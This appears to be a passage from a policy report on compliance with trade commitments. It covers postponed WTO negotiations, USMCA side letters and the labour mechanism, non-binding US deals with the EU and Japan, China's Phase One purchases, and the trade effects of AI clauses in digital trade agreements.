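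Convergence does not establish compliance, however, because most of these agreements call only loosely for alignment with international standards. Two countries can keep their promises without converging, and they can also converge when they never promised to. Biffi's estimate is closer to a measure of effect, but governments that already intend to align their rules have good reason to create more committees, and might have converged with fewer. Weighting by past conduct cannot fully remove this difference in intentions from the comparison.

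Another weakness of the distance measure, shown in Biffi's appendix, is that a country's score mainly reflects how many rules it has. Two countries with equally long but contradictory rulebooks could appear close together, and a country could "converge" on a stricter neighbour by adding rules that block the neighbour's goods. Farm products also have the least weight in the score, although most of the index's questions are about food safety.

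The result is harder to interpret because four of the 18 questions give an agreement a higher score for having less adjudication. The high-scoring group therefore mixes agreements that have many committees with agreements that have weak courts, and the study cannot show whether committees work better with or without a tribunal. Separate results for committees and adjudication would help.

The working paper is also unclear about how many pairs of countries Biffi studied. He gives 90 when describing the design, 190 when presenting the main result and 283 in the conclusion, but elsewhere he gives 283 as the number of agreements used to calculate the average index score. Until he reconciles these figures, the 5 per cent estimate is best read as early evidence that committees may help.

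### Food safety between the EU and Japan

Biffi's case study examines the work of one committee. In the trade agreement with the EU that took effect in February 2019, Japan agreed to large tariff cuts on European food. Its main farm lobby, Japan Agricultural Cooperatives, wanted to delay their impact, and food-safety approvals offered a way to do so. Japan assessed each member state separately, even when an EU-wide rule covered the product, and a second country's application went through the same long procedure as the first.

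The agreement did not forbid this. Under Article 6.7.2, the importing side "should" apply its import conditions consistently across the exporter's territory if asked. But the agreement also created a joint food safety committee of officials from the Japanese farm, health and foreign ministries and their European counterparts.

At the committee's first meeting, in October 2019, EU officials complained about how long Japanese procedures took. They put simplification on the agenda of the second meeting. At the third, in December 2021, they proposed separate talks between technical experts. The EU recorded progress on some beef products in 2021. By 2024 it reported full convergence on checks for avian influenza in poultry, after Japan stopped banning poultry from the whole EU in response to local outbreaks. Japan had still not fully streamlined its country-by-country assessments when Biffi wrote.

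Japan, for its part, wanted the EU to lift the restrictions it had placed on food imports from the area affected by the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Japanese officials pressed the point in the committee until 2021. The EU eased the restrictions in 2019 and lifted the last of them in 2023. Both sides therefore had something to gain from continuing to meet. Biffi does not claim that they traded concessions, since the minutes show only that both issues were on the agenda for at least three years.

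The case supports his account of how officials bargain after ratification, but his statistics might not capture the results of that bargaining. His measure mostly counts rules, so it could miss faster approvals and narrower poultry bans, both of which made a practical difference to exporters.

### Unfinished business at the World Trade Organization

The WTO's 166 members have also left many decisions for later, with poorer results. The WTO's agreement on trade in services, which took effect in January 1995, has no general emergency safeguard, which would let members restrict imports temporarily when a sudden increase harms domestic producers. Under Article X, there "shall" be negotiations on such a safeguard, and their results were to take effect within three years. Members missed the January 1998 deadline and extended it several times. In 2004 they tied it to the end of a wider round of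 services talks, which they have never concluded.

Opponents of a safeguard lost nothing when the deadline was missed. For the first three years, a government could seek to withdraw a market-opening commitment sooner than the normal rules allowed, but this right expired in 1998 whether or not the talks had succeeded. The governments that most wanted a safeguard, many of them in South-East Asia, therefore lost their interim protection.

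The 2022 WTO agreement on fisheries subsidies gave members a stronger incentive to finish negotiating. It prohibits certain subsidies, including those for illegal fishing and for fishing overexploited stocks. Members could not agree on wider limits for subsidies that encourage too many boats to catch too many fish, so they postponed them. Under Article 12, the agreement ends if members have not adopted comprehensive rules within four years of its entry into force, unless the WTO's General Council, on which all members sit, decides otherwise. The agreement entered into force in September 2025, so the deadline is September 2029. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) lists the entry into force among the developments in the WTO's latest annual report.

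The threat has not yet led to a deal. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, ministers agreed to continue negotiating and to aim for recommendations to the next conference. Six months later, members spent a week on fisheries. In Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026), Peter Ungphakorn describes the talks as deadlocked and says the week's main aim was to restart them in 2027. He blames governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and shifting tariffs, which leaves the WTO low among their priorities. He complains that members have not published what they said, so outsiders can hardly judge whether anyone is negotiating in good faith.

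WTO members repeatedly postponed a decision on whether to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded music and software. In 1998 they agreed to keep charging none until their next ministerial conference, and they launched a work programme to study electronic commerce. Jose and Kaukab (2025), in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization*, counted 128 submissions to the programme between 1998 and 2023. Opponents of this moratorium still complain that members have never clearly defined an "electronic transmission".

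Members repeatedly renewed the moratorium, with growing difficulty. Supporters, led by the United States, argued that it kept digital trade cheap and predictable, and that governments could collect sales taxes instead. India, South Africa and others objected to losing revenue and a means of protecting young digital industries, especially as more goods took digital form. In 2024 ministers extended the moratorium until 31 March 2026 or their next conference, whichever came first. Jose and Kaukab note that this was the first time ministers had stated that it would then expire.

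The WTO moratorium on e-commerce duties lapsed. The Tribune's *WTO talks conclude; no consensus on extension of e-commerce duty moratorium* describes a deadlock in Yaoundé between Brazil and the United States, which wanted five more years. Some other members favoured two years or opposed any extension. The issue returned to the General Council in Geneva. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the Council finished another meeting in October 2026 without a decision and that the moratorium remained lapsed.

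The lapse of the WTO moratorium on e-commerce tariffs does not itself impose any tariffs. Channels TV's *WTO Meeting Ends Without Fresh Agreement On E-Commerce Tariff Exemptions* (2026) points out that each member can still choose to charge nothing. If most members continue to charge nothing for years, the moratorium may have affected their conduct less than its supporters believed. Exporters have still lost the assurance it gave them.

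Some governments have tried to replace the general promise with one made only by willing members. The United States proposed such a moratorium, according to the Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO's Geneva meeting*. A separate group had already negotiated a wider agreement on electronic commerce. But Trade β Blog reported in *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) that by July the United States and Brazil had joined India and Pakistan in questioning that agreement's status within the WTO. In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the agreement's deposit, and the EU defended her.

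### Productive postponement and drift

These cases suggest three features that might turn a postponed commitment into a real one: a standing body where officials meet, a deadline for a decision, and a consequence for missing it.

| Postponed matter | Standing body | Date | Consequence of failure | Position in latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese approvals of EU food | Joint committee | None | None specified | Partial progress |
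| Services safeguards | WTO working party | January 1998, then extended | None for opponents | No agreement |
| Wider fisheries rules | WTO negotiating group | September 2029 | Existing agreement ends | Talks deadlocked |
| Duties on electronic transmissions | General Council and four other WTO bodies | Successive ministerial conferences | Moratorium ends | Lapsed in March 2026 |

A standing body lets a party keep raising an issue. EU officials could bring up Japanese approvals at every meeting, and Japan had to send someone to answer. But meetings alone are not enough, because every case had a standing body, including those where nothing happened. A deadline did not save the services talks either, because members could move it, and those who preferred the status quo lost nothing when they did.

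The consequence matters most when it falls on a party that can block agreement. The expiry of the e-commerce moratorium put pressure on the United States, which wanted to keep it, but members that wanted it to end only had to withhold their consent. The fisheries clause has a similar weakness, because it puts pressure on governments that value the existing agreement, while a government that wants the agreement to end can wait. Since the WTO normally decides by consensus, that government can also block an extension on its own.

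Four cases are too few to determine how much each feature contributed. The EU and Japan made progress with no deadline and no penalty, perhaps because only two parties had to agree and each wanted something from the other. The ozone negotiators moved from a research treaty to binding cuts in two years as the scientific evidence grew. A consequence for failure probably matters more when there are many parties and some benefit from delay.

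Drafters can make delay less attractive by specifying in advance what happens if talks fail. Under the British agreement with New Zealand, for example, the two governments must exchange import data for fifteen years, and the period then continues automatically for another five unless a joint sub-committee agrees otherwise. A promise to consult on training runs could likewise provide that a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations will apply from a fixed date unless the parties agree on another figure. A government that wanted a higher limit would then have a reason to negotiate. Defaults could also apply to AI risk thresholds that governments have postponed, or to safeguards that developers have yet to define in their own policies. But a government that dislikes the default may refuse to sign, so negotiators must agree on it before they can postpone the remaining questions.

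## Side letters and non-binding trade deals

A government that refuses a term in the main text of a trade agreement may still accept it in a separate letter. Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, writes in *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* that side letters let two parties clarify matters between them without affecting the other signatories. Canada and the United States exchanged letters on car tariffs, energy, wine and water alongside that agreement, which the United States calls the USMCA. In 2025 the United States went further and made entire trade deals with the EU and Japan in non-binding form.

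### What changes outside the main text

A side letter can take effect long before the agreement it accompanies. The American letters to Canada on national-security tariffs entered into force on 30 November 2018, according to Global Affairs Canada's *U.S. Section 232 side letters summary*. The USMCA needed votes in both houses of Congress and entered into force only on 1 July 2020. In the meantime, House Democrats used their power over the agreement to reopen it and add stronger labour rules, as *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen, 2024) recounts.

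A promise made without the legislature also has less support at home. In *Operationalizing Package Treaties* (2024), Claussen found that the United States writes only a small part of each trade agreement into domestic law. What happens afterwards depends most on how much discretion officials have and how they use it. If Congress has not enacted a promise, a later president may be able to ignore it without breaking American law, even if doing so breaks international law.

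Side letters can be public. The US trade office posts the USMCA letters on its website next to the main text, whereas the American assurance about missiles in Turkey was secret. Putting a promise in a separate letter makes it easier to drop that promise and keep the rest. A government that left the USMCA would lose its tariff preferences for the whole economy. If it only disregards a letter, its partner has to decide whether responding to the breach is worth endangering the main agreement.

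The drafting of a side letter determines whether a partner can take it to a tribunal. After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the remaining countries concluded a revised version, the CPTPP. Canada had already negotiated terms with Japan for its car exports, parallel to an American annex, and preserved them in a side letter. Japan agreed to simplify certain tests, recognise American safety standards for cars made in Canada, and treat Canadian cars like Japanese ones in noise and exhaust certification.

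In testimony to legislators published by openparliament.ca, a Canadian negotiator said that Canada had negotiated its CPTPP letters "in order for them to be fully enforceable". If one party failed to carry out a letter, the other could take the complaint to a panel under the main agreement. The negotiator spoke before the agreement entered into force and gave only Canada's understanding of it. Without a link to the panels, Canada would have had no tribunal to turn to if Japan broke the same promises. If the two governments had also used the vocabulary that Hollis associates with political commitments, Canada might have had no legal complaint.

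### Labour rights under NAFTA and the USMCA

NAFTA's labour promises were in a binding side agreement, but governments could take very few of them to a dispute panel. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes eleven guiding principles on workers' rights and a dispute procedure that fully covered only workplace safety, child labour and minimum wages.

Under the *North American Agreement on Labor Cooperation*, someone who believed that Mexico was not enforcing its labour law could complain to an office in the US Department of Labor. The office could review the complaint and recommend talks between ministers. If the talks failed, a government could ask for a committee of experts, which worked "in a non-adversarial manner" and looked only at safety and other technical standards. The last step was an arbitral panel, which required the votes of two of the three governments. The complaint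 also had to concern a trade-related and "persistent pattern of failure" to enforce the law on one of the three subjects. Complaints about the right to form a union could go no further than ministers.

Human Rights Watch found in *Trading Away Rights* (2001) that the three countries' offices had issued twelve case reports and recommended ministerial talks in all but one. A complaint about farm workers in the United States illustrates the usual result. Mexico's office accepted it in July 1998 and reported in August 1999. The two countries' labour ministers signed an agreement in May 2000, which led to a public outreach session for farm workers in Yakima, Washington, in August 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Submissions under the North American Agreement on Labor Cooperation (NAALC)*. The AFL-CIO (2014), the main American union federation, called the procedures "exceedingly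 slow and cumbersome" and saw no reasonable possibility of sanctions.

Each complaint under the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism concerns a single workplace. Anyone can petition the US government, and workers can use an anonymous hotline. If a committee led by the US Trade Representative (USTR) and the Secretary of Labor finds enough evidence that a Mexican plant is denying workers their union rights, it asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has ten days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish. Meanwhile, the United States can suspend the final settlement of import duties on the plant's goods, which leaves importers unsure what they will owe. If Mexico confirms the violation, the two governments agree on remedies. If they disagree about whether a violation occurred, either can request a panel. A plant that does not comply can lose its tariff benefits.

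The duties at stake can be large. One of the first two cases concerned a General Motors plant in Silao that made pickup trucks, and the importer risked having to pay the normal American tariff of 25 per cent on them. In February 2022 the plant's workers voted for a new union, which won a raise of 8.5 per cent that year, when inflation was just under 8 per cent, and another 10 per cent the next year.

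| | NAFTA side agreement | USMCA mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a complaint | A government's enforcement of its labour law | Union rights at one workplace |
| Time limit for the first review | None comparable | 45 days |
| Cases | More than 20 complaints to the US office, 13 reviewed | At least 50 US requests by 13 October 2026 |
| Usual outcome | Talks between ministers | Back pay, reinstatement, training or a union vote |
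| Penalty | Possible only after a panel on three subjects | Duties in suspense, then loss of tariff benefits |

The NAFTA figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Labor Enforcement Issues in U.S. FTAs*, and the USMCA total from ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker kept by an association of trade-compliance professionals. USTR (2024) reported that the company at one plant paid more than $600,000 in back pay to at least 154 dismissed workers. By July 2025 USTR had counted 26 resolved cases and more than $6 million in back pay and benefits.

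Later cases have brought less lasting change. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) covers the 37 cases the United States had opened by June 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the concluded cases led to the reinstatement of dismissed workers. But most cases opened since 2023 have produced neither a new union nor a new collective agreement. One company closed its plant instead of carrying out the agreed remedies.

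This comparison cannot show that labour rules work better in the main text. Other American trade agreements already had labour chapters, and the one dispute that reached a panel, against Guatemala, took more than a decade, and the United States lost. *Consequences of Non-Compliance of Labor Provisions* (2022), a US International Trade Commission staff paper, attributes the weakness of the earlier provisions to ambiguous wording and long procedures. The USMCA changed both, as well as moving the labour rules into the main text.

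Mexico was also reforming its own labour system, partly because the USMCA required it. It amended its constitution in 2017 and its federal labour law in 2019, and set aside over $70 million for new courts, inspectors and other bodies. By the reform's deadline in May 2023, workers had approved 17,098 existing collective agreements covering about 4 million people, while the first eleven American cases covered about 16,500 workers. The US Congress also provided $180 million to support the reform and $30 million for monitoring, so the mechanism had help that most trade promises do not get.

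The case counts also measure different things, since a NAFTA complaint could concern a whole country's practice, while each USMCA case concerns one plant. The USMCA mechanism does not show how the United States would respond to similar pressure, because Mexico can bring a claim about an American plant only if the plant is already under an enforced order of the US labour board.

### Protection from American car tariffs

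The USMCA letters on national-security tariffs were meant to restrain the United States. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In May 2018, during the talks to replace NAFTA, the Trump administration opened a Section 232 investigation into imported cars. "How do we protect ourselves? With a side letter," the Mexican minister Guajardo told reporters, according to Mexico News Daily.

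Canada and Mexico obtained similar terms:

- At least 60 days' exemption from new Section 232 tariffs, to allow time for negotiation.
- If tariffs on cars followed, a yearly exemption for 2.6 million cars from each country and for all light trucks.
- A yearly exemption for parts, worth $32.4 billion for Canada and $108 billion for Mexico.
- For cars and parts that did not meet the USMCA's origin rules, a ceiling at the tariff rate of August 2018, in effect 2.5 per cent.

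Canada's car quota exceeded its entire production capacity, so it amounted to a full exemption.

In March 2025 President Trump, back in office, revived the old investigation and announced tariffs of 25 per cent on cars from 3 April. Lawder and Shepardson of Reuters reported in *No sign Trump will honor US auto tariff protections* that officials did not mention the letters and that Canadian and Mexican cars received no 60-day delay. For cars that met the USMCA's rules, the tariff would apply only to the value of their non-US content. A $40,000 Canadian car with half its content from the United States would therefore face a tariff of $5,000, whereas under the letter it would have faced none.

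Parts that met the USMCA's rules were to stay exempt until the government set up a process for taxing their foreign content, and they were still exempt according to *Automotive Trade Risks Escalate*, a guide to the 2026 rules by the law firm Baker Donelson. For these parts, the United States acted consistently with the letters, but the exemption came from the new tariff rules and could end without any change to the letters.

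Canada said that it fully expected the United States to honour the deal. Schwab reported in The Detroit News that Volkswagen had told USTR the tariffs violated "binding" side letters. The White House did not answer Reuters' questions about the protections, so the dispute was not about competing readings of the text. The number of cars was fixed and the tariff rate was published, so anyone could see that the tariffs did not match the promise. Clear wording and good observation, the two parts of verifiability in the earlier model, were not enough to secure compliance.

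Canada had kept the right to retaliate with measures of equal commercial effect and to challenge the tariffs at the WTO. But Bown and Claussen explain that because the American economy is so much larger, the United States can raise trade barriers that hurt its neighbours more than itself. Canada and Mexico had also already delivered their side of the bargain. The letters had removed a major obstacle to completing the USMCA, and by 2025 neither country could withdraw its consent without risking the rest of its access to the American market.

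### Framework deals with the EU and Japan

The EU and Japan also negotiated under tariff threats, but their 2025 deals with the United States were not even presented as treaties. At a WTO committee that September, China asked when the parties would notify the WTO of the deals. WTO rules let countries give each other special tariff rates in a free-trade area if it covers substantially all their trade. Otherwise, the most-favoured-nation rule requires them to offer the same rates to every WTO member.

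Japan said that its deal "is not a legally binding agreement" and that it had made no tariff concessions, Kanth (2025) reported in *WTO Members assert bilateral trade deals with US are non-binding*. The EU and the United States also described their joint statement as non-binding. That description gave them an argument against notifying the statement to the WTO, but it does not settle whether their tariffs comply with WTO rules. The most-favoured-nation rule applies to the duties a country charges, so an EU tariff cut for American goods alone raises the same question whether or not the deal behind it is binding.

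Although the EU deal was non-binding, both sides began to carry it out. Magaldi Sardella and Mantuano, in *An Agreement in Name Only*, and Liakopoulos (2026), in *The Framework Agreement of 21 August 2025*, describe the main steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2025 | The two sides announce the deal |
| 5 August 2025 | The EU suspends its planned counter-tariffs |
| 7 August 2025 | The United States applies a 15 per cent rate to most EU goods |
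| 21 August 2025 | The two sides publish their joint statement |
| 28 August 2025 | The European Commission proposes laws to cut EU tariffs |
| 20 May 2026 | The European Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement on the laws |

The American president could act by executive order, but the EU needed legislation to cut its tariffs, even though the Commission had negotiated without the Council directives that EU law requires for a trade treaty. Almost nine months passed between the legislative proposal and a provisional agreement, which still required formal adoption.

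The European Parliament used the time to add conditions. The Commission may suspend the tariff cuts if a surge of American imports seriously injures European producers. It may also suspend concessions on steel and aluminium if the United States has not removed duties above 15 per cent on EU exports by 31 December 2026. The cuts expire at the end of 2029. A treaty would have committed the EU without the conditions Parliament later added, unless EU negotiators had persuaded the United States to accept them.

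Both sides made uneven progress. American duties on European cars fell from 27.5 to 15 per cent, but the steel and aluminium duties stayed in place pending separate talks. The EU agreed to remove its remaining duties on American industrial goods, about two-thirds of which already entered duty-free. The joint statement also covers large purchases of American energy and chips and $600 billion of investment, both of which depend heavily on private companies. Liakopoulos regards the whole text as a political framework for later negotiation.

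The American tariff ceiling of 15 per cent was half the rate the administration had threatened, but European spirits had previously faced an average duty of only 4.8 per cent. The United States could therefore comply fully with its promise and still leave many exporters worse off than at the start of 2025.

The United States carried out part of the Japanese deal through an executive order on 4 September 2025, but told the WTO that the order did not make the framework binding. According to China, the deal set a baseline tariff of 15 per cent, and Japan was to buy more American rice and $8 billion of farm goods a year. Japan told the WTO that it was making no tariff concessions. If so, its side of the deal consists largely of purchases and import quotas, which may not require the public legislative process that the EU had to follow. Trade statistics can show whether purchases rise if the governments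 agree on which products count and on the starting level.

### China's purchase targets

In January 2020, the United States and China signed the "Phase One" agreement to pause their trade war. The binding agreement committed China to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, counted purchases of $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent of that total. Schonberg (2021), in *Reviewing China's Phase One Purchases in 2020*, had put the figure for the first year at 58 per cent.

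Since the 2017 level over two years was $302.4 billion, China finished $13.6 billion below the point from which the extra purchases were supposed to begin. Results varied by sector:

| Sector | Share of target | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 83% | Recovery from Chinese trade-war tariffs |
| Manufactured goods | 59% | Weak sales of cars and aircraft |
| Services | 52% | Collapse of travel in the pandemic |
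| Energy | 37% | Very high target, limited export capacity |

Energy had the lowest compliance, but American energy exports to China in 2021 were more than double their level before the trade war. Pork exports exceeded expectations, but China had already increased its imports in 2019 after an outbreak of swine fever. How closely a sector met its target is therefore a poor measure of how much the promise changed Chinese purchases.

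Bown estimated that American exports would have been $26 billion higher in 2020 and $39 billion higher in 2021 if they had followed wider trends in Chinese imports and American services exports. But this scenario assumes that neither the trade war nor the agreement happened, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of the purchase promise. Exports of products outside the agreement did even worse than exports of those it covered. The targets may have steered Chinese buyers towards covered products without raising total purchases.

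Some of the shortfall resembles the incapacity that Chayes and Chayes described. The pandemic kept Chinese tourists and students at home, and regulators had grounded a major Boeing model after two crashes. American energy producers had warned in January 2020 that they lacked the capacity to supply the promised amounts. The governments had also left most of their tariffs in place, which made the purchases more expensive. Because the targets were precise, observers could easily see that China had missed them, but they could not easily tell how much of the shortfall was China's fault.

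### Bargaining power and changes of government

The labour mechanism has survived two changes of administration. The first Trump administration and House Democrats created it. The Biden administration used it 31 times, according to HR Policy Global. If ICPA's count of at least 50 cases is comparable, the second Trump administration had added about 19 by mid-October 2026.

Part of the reason is that the mechanism serves both parties' aims. The U.S. Department of Labor now presents it as a way to stop Mexican plants from holding down wages and undercutting American workers. When USTR opened a case against a Yokohama tyre plant in Mexico in September 2026, it linked the action to the closure of the company's factory in Virginia and the loss of nearly 600 jobs. The mechanism also has its own staff and budget, and unions have a reason to file petitions. The tariff letters mainly protected foreign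 producers, and American officials had little to gain from invoking them.

Trump was president both when his trade representative signed the tariff letters and when the United States imposed tariffs contrary to them, so a change of government does not explain why the letters were not honoured. By June 2020, more than six months before Joe Biden took office, China had bought only 54 per cent of what it should have by then, so the change of administration does not explain its shortfall either.

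Bargaining power explains more of the pattern. The United States can threaten a Mexican plant with duties with little harm to itself, while Canada would suffer heavily in a tariff war over the car letters. The EU kept working on a non-binding promise partly because the alternative was a higher American tariff. China was better able to resist pressure, although the pandemic makes its conduct hard to interpret. Since the United States is a party to every deal here except the CPTPP letters, these cases cannot separate the effect of legal form from that of American power.

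Unequal power also limits what even a strong enforcement clause can achieve. In July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA, which left the labour obligations in force but made the whole agreement subject to annual reviews. The EU has kept some leverage through its steel and aluminium deadline, but the Commission will have to decide whether to use that leverage and risk new American tariffs.

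## Clauses on AI in trade agreements

Governments have also put promises about AI into trade treaties, usually in chapters on digital trade. The treaties are binding, but governments agree only to cooperate in most of the AI articles. Two economists estimate that loosely worded digital clauses increase trade almost as much as strict ones. If they are right, precise legal duties may matter less than lawyers tend to assume.

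### The first AI articles

Singapore has done the most to bring AI into trade law. *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) lists five "digital economy agreements" signed between 2019 and 2022. Singapore signed two of them in 2020, one with Australia and the other, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), with Chile and New Zealand. It signed two more in 2022, one with Britain and one with South Korea. The fifth is between the United States and Japan.

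All four of Singapore's agreements have an article on AI in which the governments aim to work together on frameworks for its "trusted, safe and responsible use". This aim appears in Article 31 of the agreement with Australia, Article 8.2 of DEPA and the later texts. The agreement between Britain and Singapore has the most detail. Its subjects for cooperation include unintended bias, industry-led technical standards, algorithmic transparency, joint trials and investment opportunities. Britain's trade agreement with New Zealand ties the shared frameworks to the principles of international bodies such as the OECD. As of late 2023, no AI article in a trade agreement mentioned human rights.

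Breaches of these promises to cooperate would be hard to detect. If British and Singaporean officials held a single seminar on algorithmic transparency in five years, either government could say that it had cooperated. The probability that partners recognise a breach, s in the earlier model of compliance, would therefore be close to zero.

The EU and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement in May 2025. The *Policy Intelligence Report* (2026) of the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, presents the agreement mainly as a way to ease data flows and make digital systems work together. The DCO has also drafted a template for such treaties. Its staff first compared its members' national rules in several fields, including AI, according to the DCO's *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026). The template creates no obligations unless governments copy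 its language into a treaty of their own.

### Which verbs oblige

Whether an article requires anything depends largely on its verbs. Four provisions on other digital and copyright matters, one of them from an older American agreement with Jordan, illustrate the range:

| Provision | Wording | What it requires | Likely TAPED code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPA, Article 9.3, on the public domain | "recognise the importance of" | Nothing | Soft |
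| CPTPP, Article 18.66, on copyright | "shall endeavour to achieve" a balance | An effort | Soft |
| DEPA, Article 11.1, on digital inclusion | "shall cooperate on matters relating to" | Some cooperation, of no fixed amount | Soft |
| Jordan–US agreement, Article 4.16, on copyright | "shall confine limitations or exceptions" to special cases | A specific result | Hard |

The last column applies the rules of TAPED, a database of digital trade provisions at the University of Lucerne. Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller report in *TAPED* that the database covered more than 467 agreements and 130 coded items in September 2026.

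*Codebook TAPED* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025) sorts provisions by verbs much like those on Hollis's list. It classifies mandatory provisions as hard and promises of best efforts as soft, even if those promises begin with "shall".

TAPED has a separate rule for cooperation clauses, which it codes as soft unless the treaty makes the obligation to cooperate explicit "within a specific framework and time". It would code a clause saying that two governments "shall cooperate on the safety of large training runs" as soft, despite the "shall". A clause saying that a joint committee "shall meet every six months and shall adopt a common reporting form by 1 March 2028" would probably be hard, because it includes a standing body and a date. Both features also helped postponed commitments in earlier cases.

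TAPED's soft category is broader than the legal category of non-binding commitments. The database excludes agreements that are non-binding as a whole, such as "digital partnerships", so every soft provision in it belongs to a treaty. Such a provision may still be legally binding, as Lithuania's duty to negotiate with Poland was.

Coding a commitment as hard does not mean that a tribunal can hear a complaint about it. *Codebook TAPED* (Burri, Vasquez Callo-Müller and Polanco, 2022) reserved the label, in its rules for January 2022, for commitments that another party could enforce. The 2025 rules record access to dispute settlement separately. This distinction matters because the digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan has no dispute settlement provision. Burri and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many recent digital chapters are open to dispute settlement. They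 write "less than half", then give 28 of 49 agreements, and list only 17.

### Hard rules that affect AI

Some of the strictest digital clauses affect AI without mentioning it. Burri and colleagues give these totals for the 432 agreements in the database in November 2023:

| Subject | Agreements with a provision | Of these, binding |
|---|---|---|
| Paperless trading | 107 | 19 |
| Free movement of data | 49 | 30 |
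| Limits on requirements to store data locally | 32 | 30 |
| Limits on demands for source code | 23 | 22 |

The table shows that most provisions on paperless trading are soft, although the subject is uncontroversial, while nearly all of those on the more difficult subjects of source code and data storage are hard. One explanation is that governments that dislike a rule on source code leave the subject out of their agreements, so the table counts only willing partners, whereas few governments would refuse a soft provision on paperless trading.

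The source code clauses could affect AI oversight because they prohibit a government from demanding access to a company's source code as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. At least six agreements extend the protection to algorithms. A government that wanted to inspect a foreign developer's code before allowing its product onto the market might need to rely on an exception. EU agreements contain several, but exceptions vary by treaty. Governments' commitments on source code in these agreements are more binding than their commitments on the responsible use of AI.

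The digital economy agreements are also firm on customs duties. All five make the WTO moratorium on duties on electronic transmissions permanent between their parties, so Singapore and Australia were still bound not to charge each other these duties after the moratorium lapsed.

### Estimating the effect on trade

In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, Sisto and van der Marel (2025) asked whether clauses on AI in preferential trade agreements (PTAs) change trade, and whether soft clauses work as well as hard ones. Members of a PTA give one another better terms than they give outsiders. Sisto and van der Marel took 22 items from TAPED that they considered relevant to AI. After removing expired agreements, they had 137 agreements with 537 provisions, of which 324 were hard and 213 (about 40 per cent) were soft.

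For each pair of countries and each year, the study measured the "depth" of hard and soft provisions separately, by counting each type and rescaling the count from 0 to 1. It then looked at exports from industries that use AI relatively often, defined as those at or above the median in a 2021 Eurostat survey of European firms. In information technology, 28 per cent of firms used at least one AI technology. The cut-off was low enough to include wood and paper products, at 7 per cent.

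Their statistical tool was a gravity model. Such models start from the observation that trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with the distance between them. In simplified form, the model here is

expected exports = exp(a × agreement + b × depth + controls)

The variable "agreement" is 1 if the two countries have a treaty with provisions of the relevant kind, and 0 otherwise. The controls account for anything that affects all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, such as a recession. They also account for fixed features of each pair of countries, such as distance or a common language, and any steady trend in trade between them. The model therefore tests whether trade between two countries rose above its own trend as their agreements became deeper.

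For hard provisions, the authors estimated a at −0.026 and b at 0.150. At the maximum depth of 1, exports in these industries were therefore higher by

exp(−0.026 + 0.150) − 1 = 13.2 per cent

The same calculation for soft provisions, with −0.019 and 0.131, gives about 11.8 per cent. These figures apply only to the deepest agreements. At a depth of 0.5, the model implies a gain of only about 5 per cent for either kind of provision.

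The authors also ran the model separately for five groups of provisions. The percentages below apply the same formula to their coefficients:

| Group | Hard provisions | Soft provisions | Trade with hard depth | Trade with soft depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duties | 97 | 0 | 13% higher | None to test |
| Data protection | 84 | 106 | 19% higher | No clear effect |
| Data flows | 30 | 28 | No clear effect | 6% higher (weak) |
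| New data and AI issues | 13 | 51 | No clear effect | 11% higher |
| Intellectual property | 100 | 28 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The result for soft clauses on data flows is significant only at the 10 per cent level, while the other three positive results are significant at 5 per cent.

Sisto and van der Marel think that hard rules work best where governments already agree. Most countries now have data protection laws, for example, many built on a similar model. Where national rules still differ, soft cooperation may help officials align standards and reduce the cost of dealing with several systems. They recommend that governments start with structured soft commitments and make them binding once norms have matured. Chayes and Chayes saw the same sequence in the ozone treaties.

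### Weaknesses in the evidence

Both main estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The paper's tables label the figures in brackets as standard errors, but they match the significance marks only if they are p-values. On that reading, if depth had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time for hard provisions and 7 per cent for soft ones. The paper suggests that its strict controls for trends explain the weak significance, which is plausible because such controls leave less variation for estimating the effect.

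A larger difficulty is that the study is hardly about AI clauses. Only one of the 22 items asks whether an agreement has a provision on AI. The group that contains it, "new data and AI issues", accounts for 12 per cent of the provisions and also covers other topics, including electronic government procurement and open government data. The trade data end in 2020, the year in which Singapore signed its agreement with Australia and DEPA. Under the 2025 codebook, TAPED codes the AI item only for agreements signed after 2021. If the study's 2022 version of TAPED followed the same rule, the AI item cannot have contributed to the estimates.

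Khorana and Mahate use a similarly broad definition in their index of "AI-relevant" rules, which covers 16 agreements involving 50 countries. Its five domains are data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government, the location of computing and domestic data infrastructure. All five matter to companies that build or sell AI, but a country could score well without promising anything about how it will govern the technology.

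The results for each group of provisions are also less distinct than they look, because governments that include one kind of provision usually include others. The depth of soft provisions on data flows correlates at 0.91 with the depth of soft provisions on new data and AI issues, and at 0.88 with the depth of hard provisions on intellectual property. With correlations this high, a model can attribute the effect of one clause to another. When Sisto and van der Marel entered hard and soft provisions together, most results held. But for intellectual property, which had shown no clear effect, hard provisions now appeared to raise trade and soft provisions to lower it.

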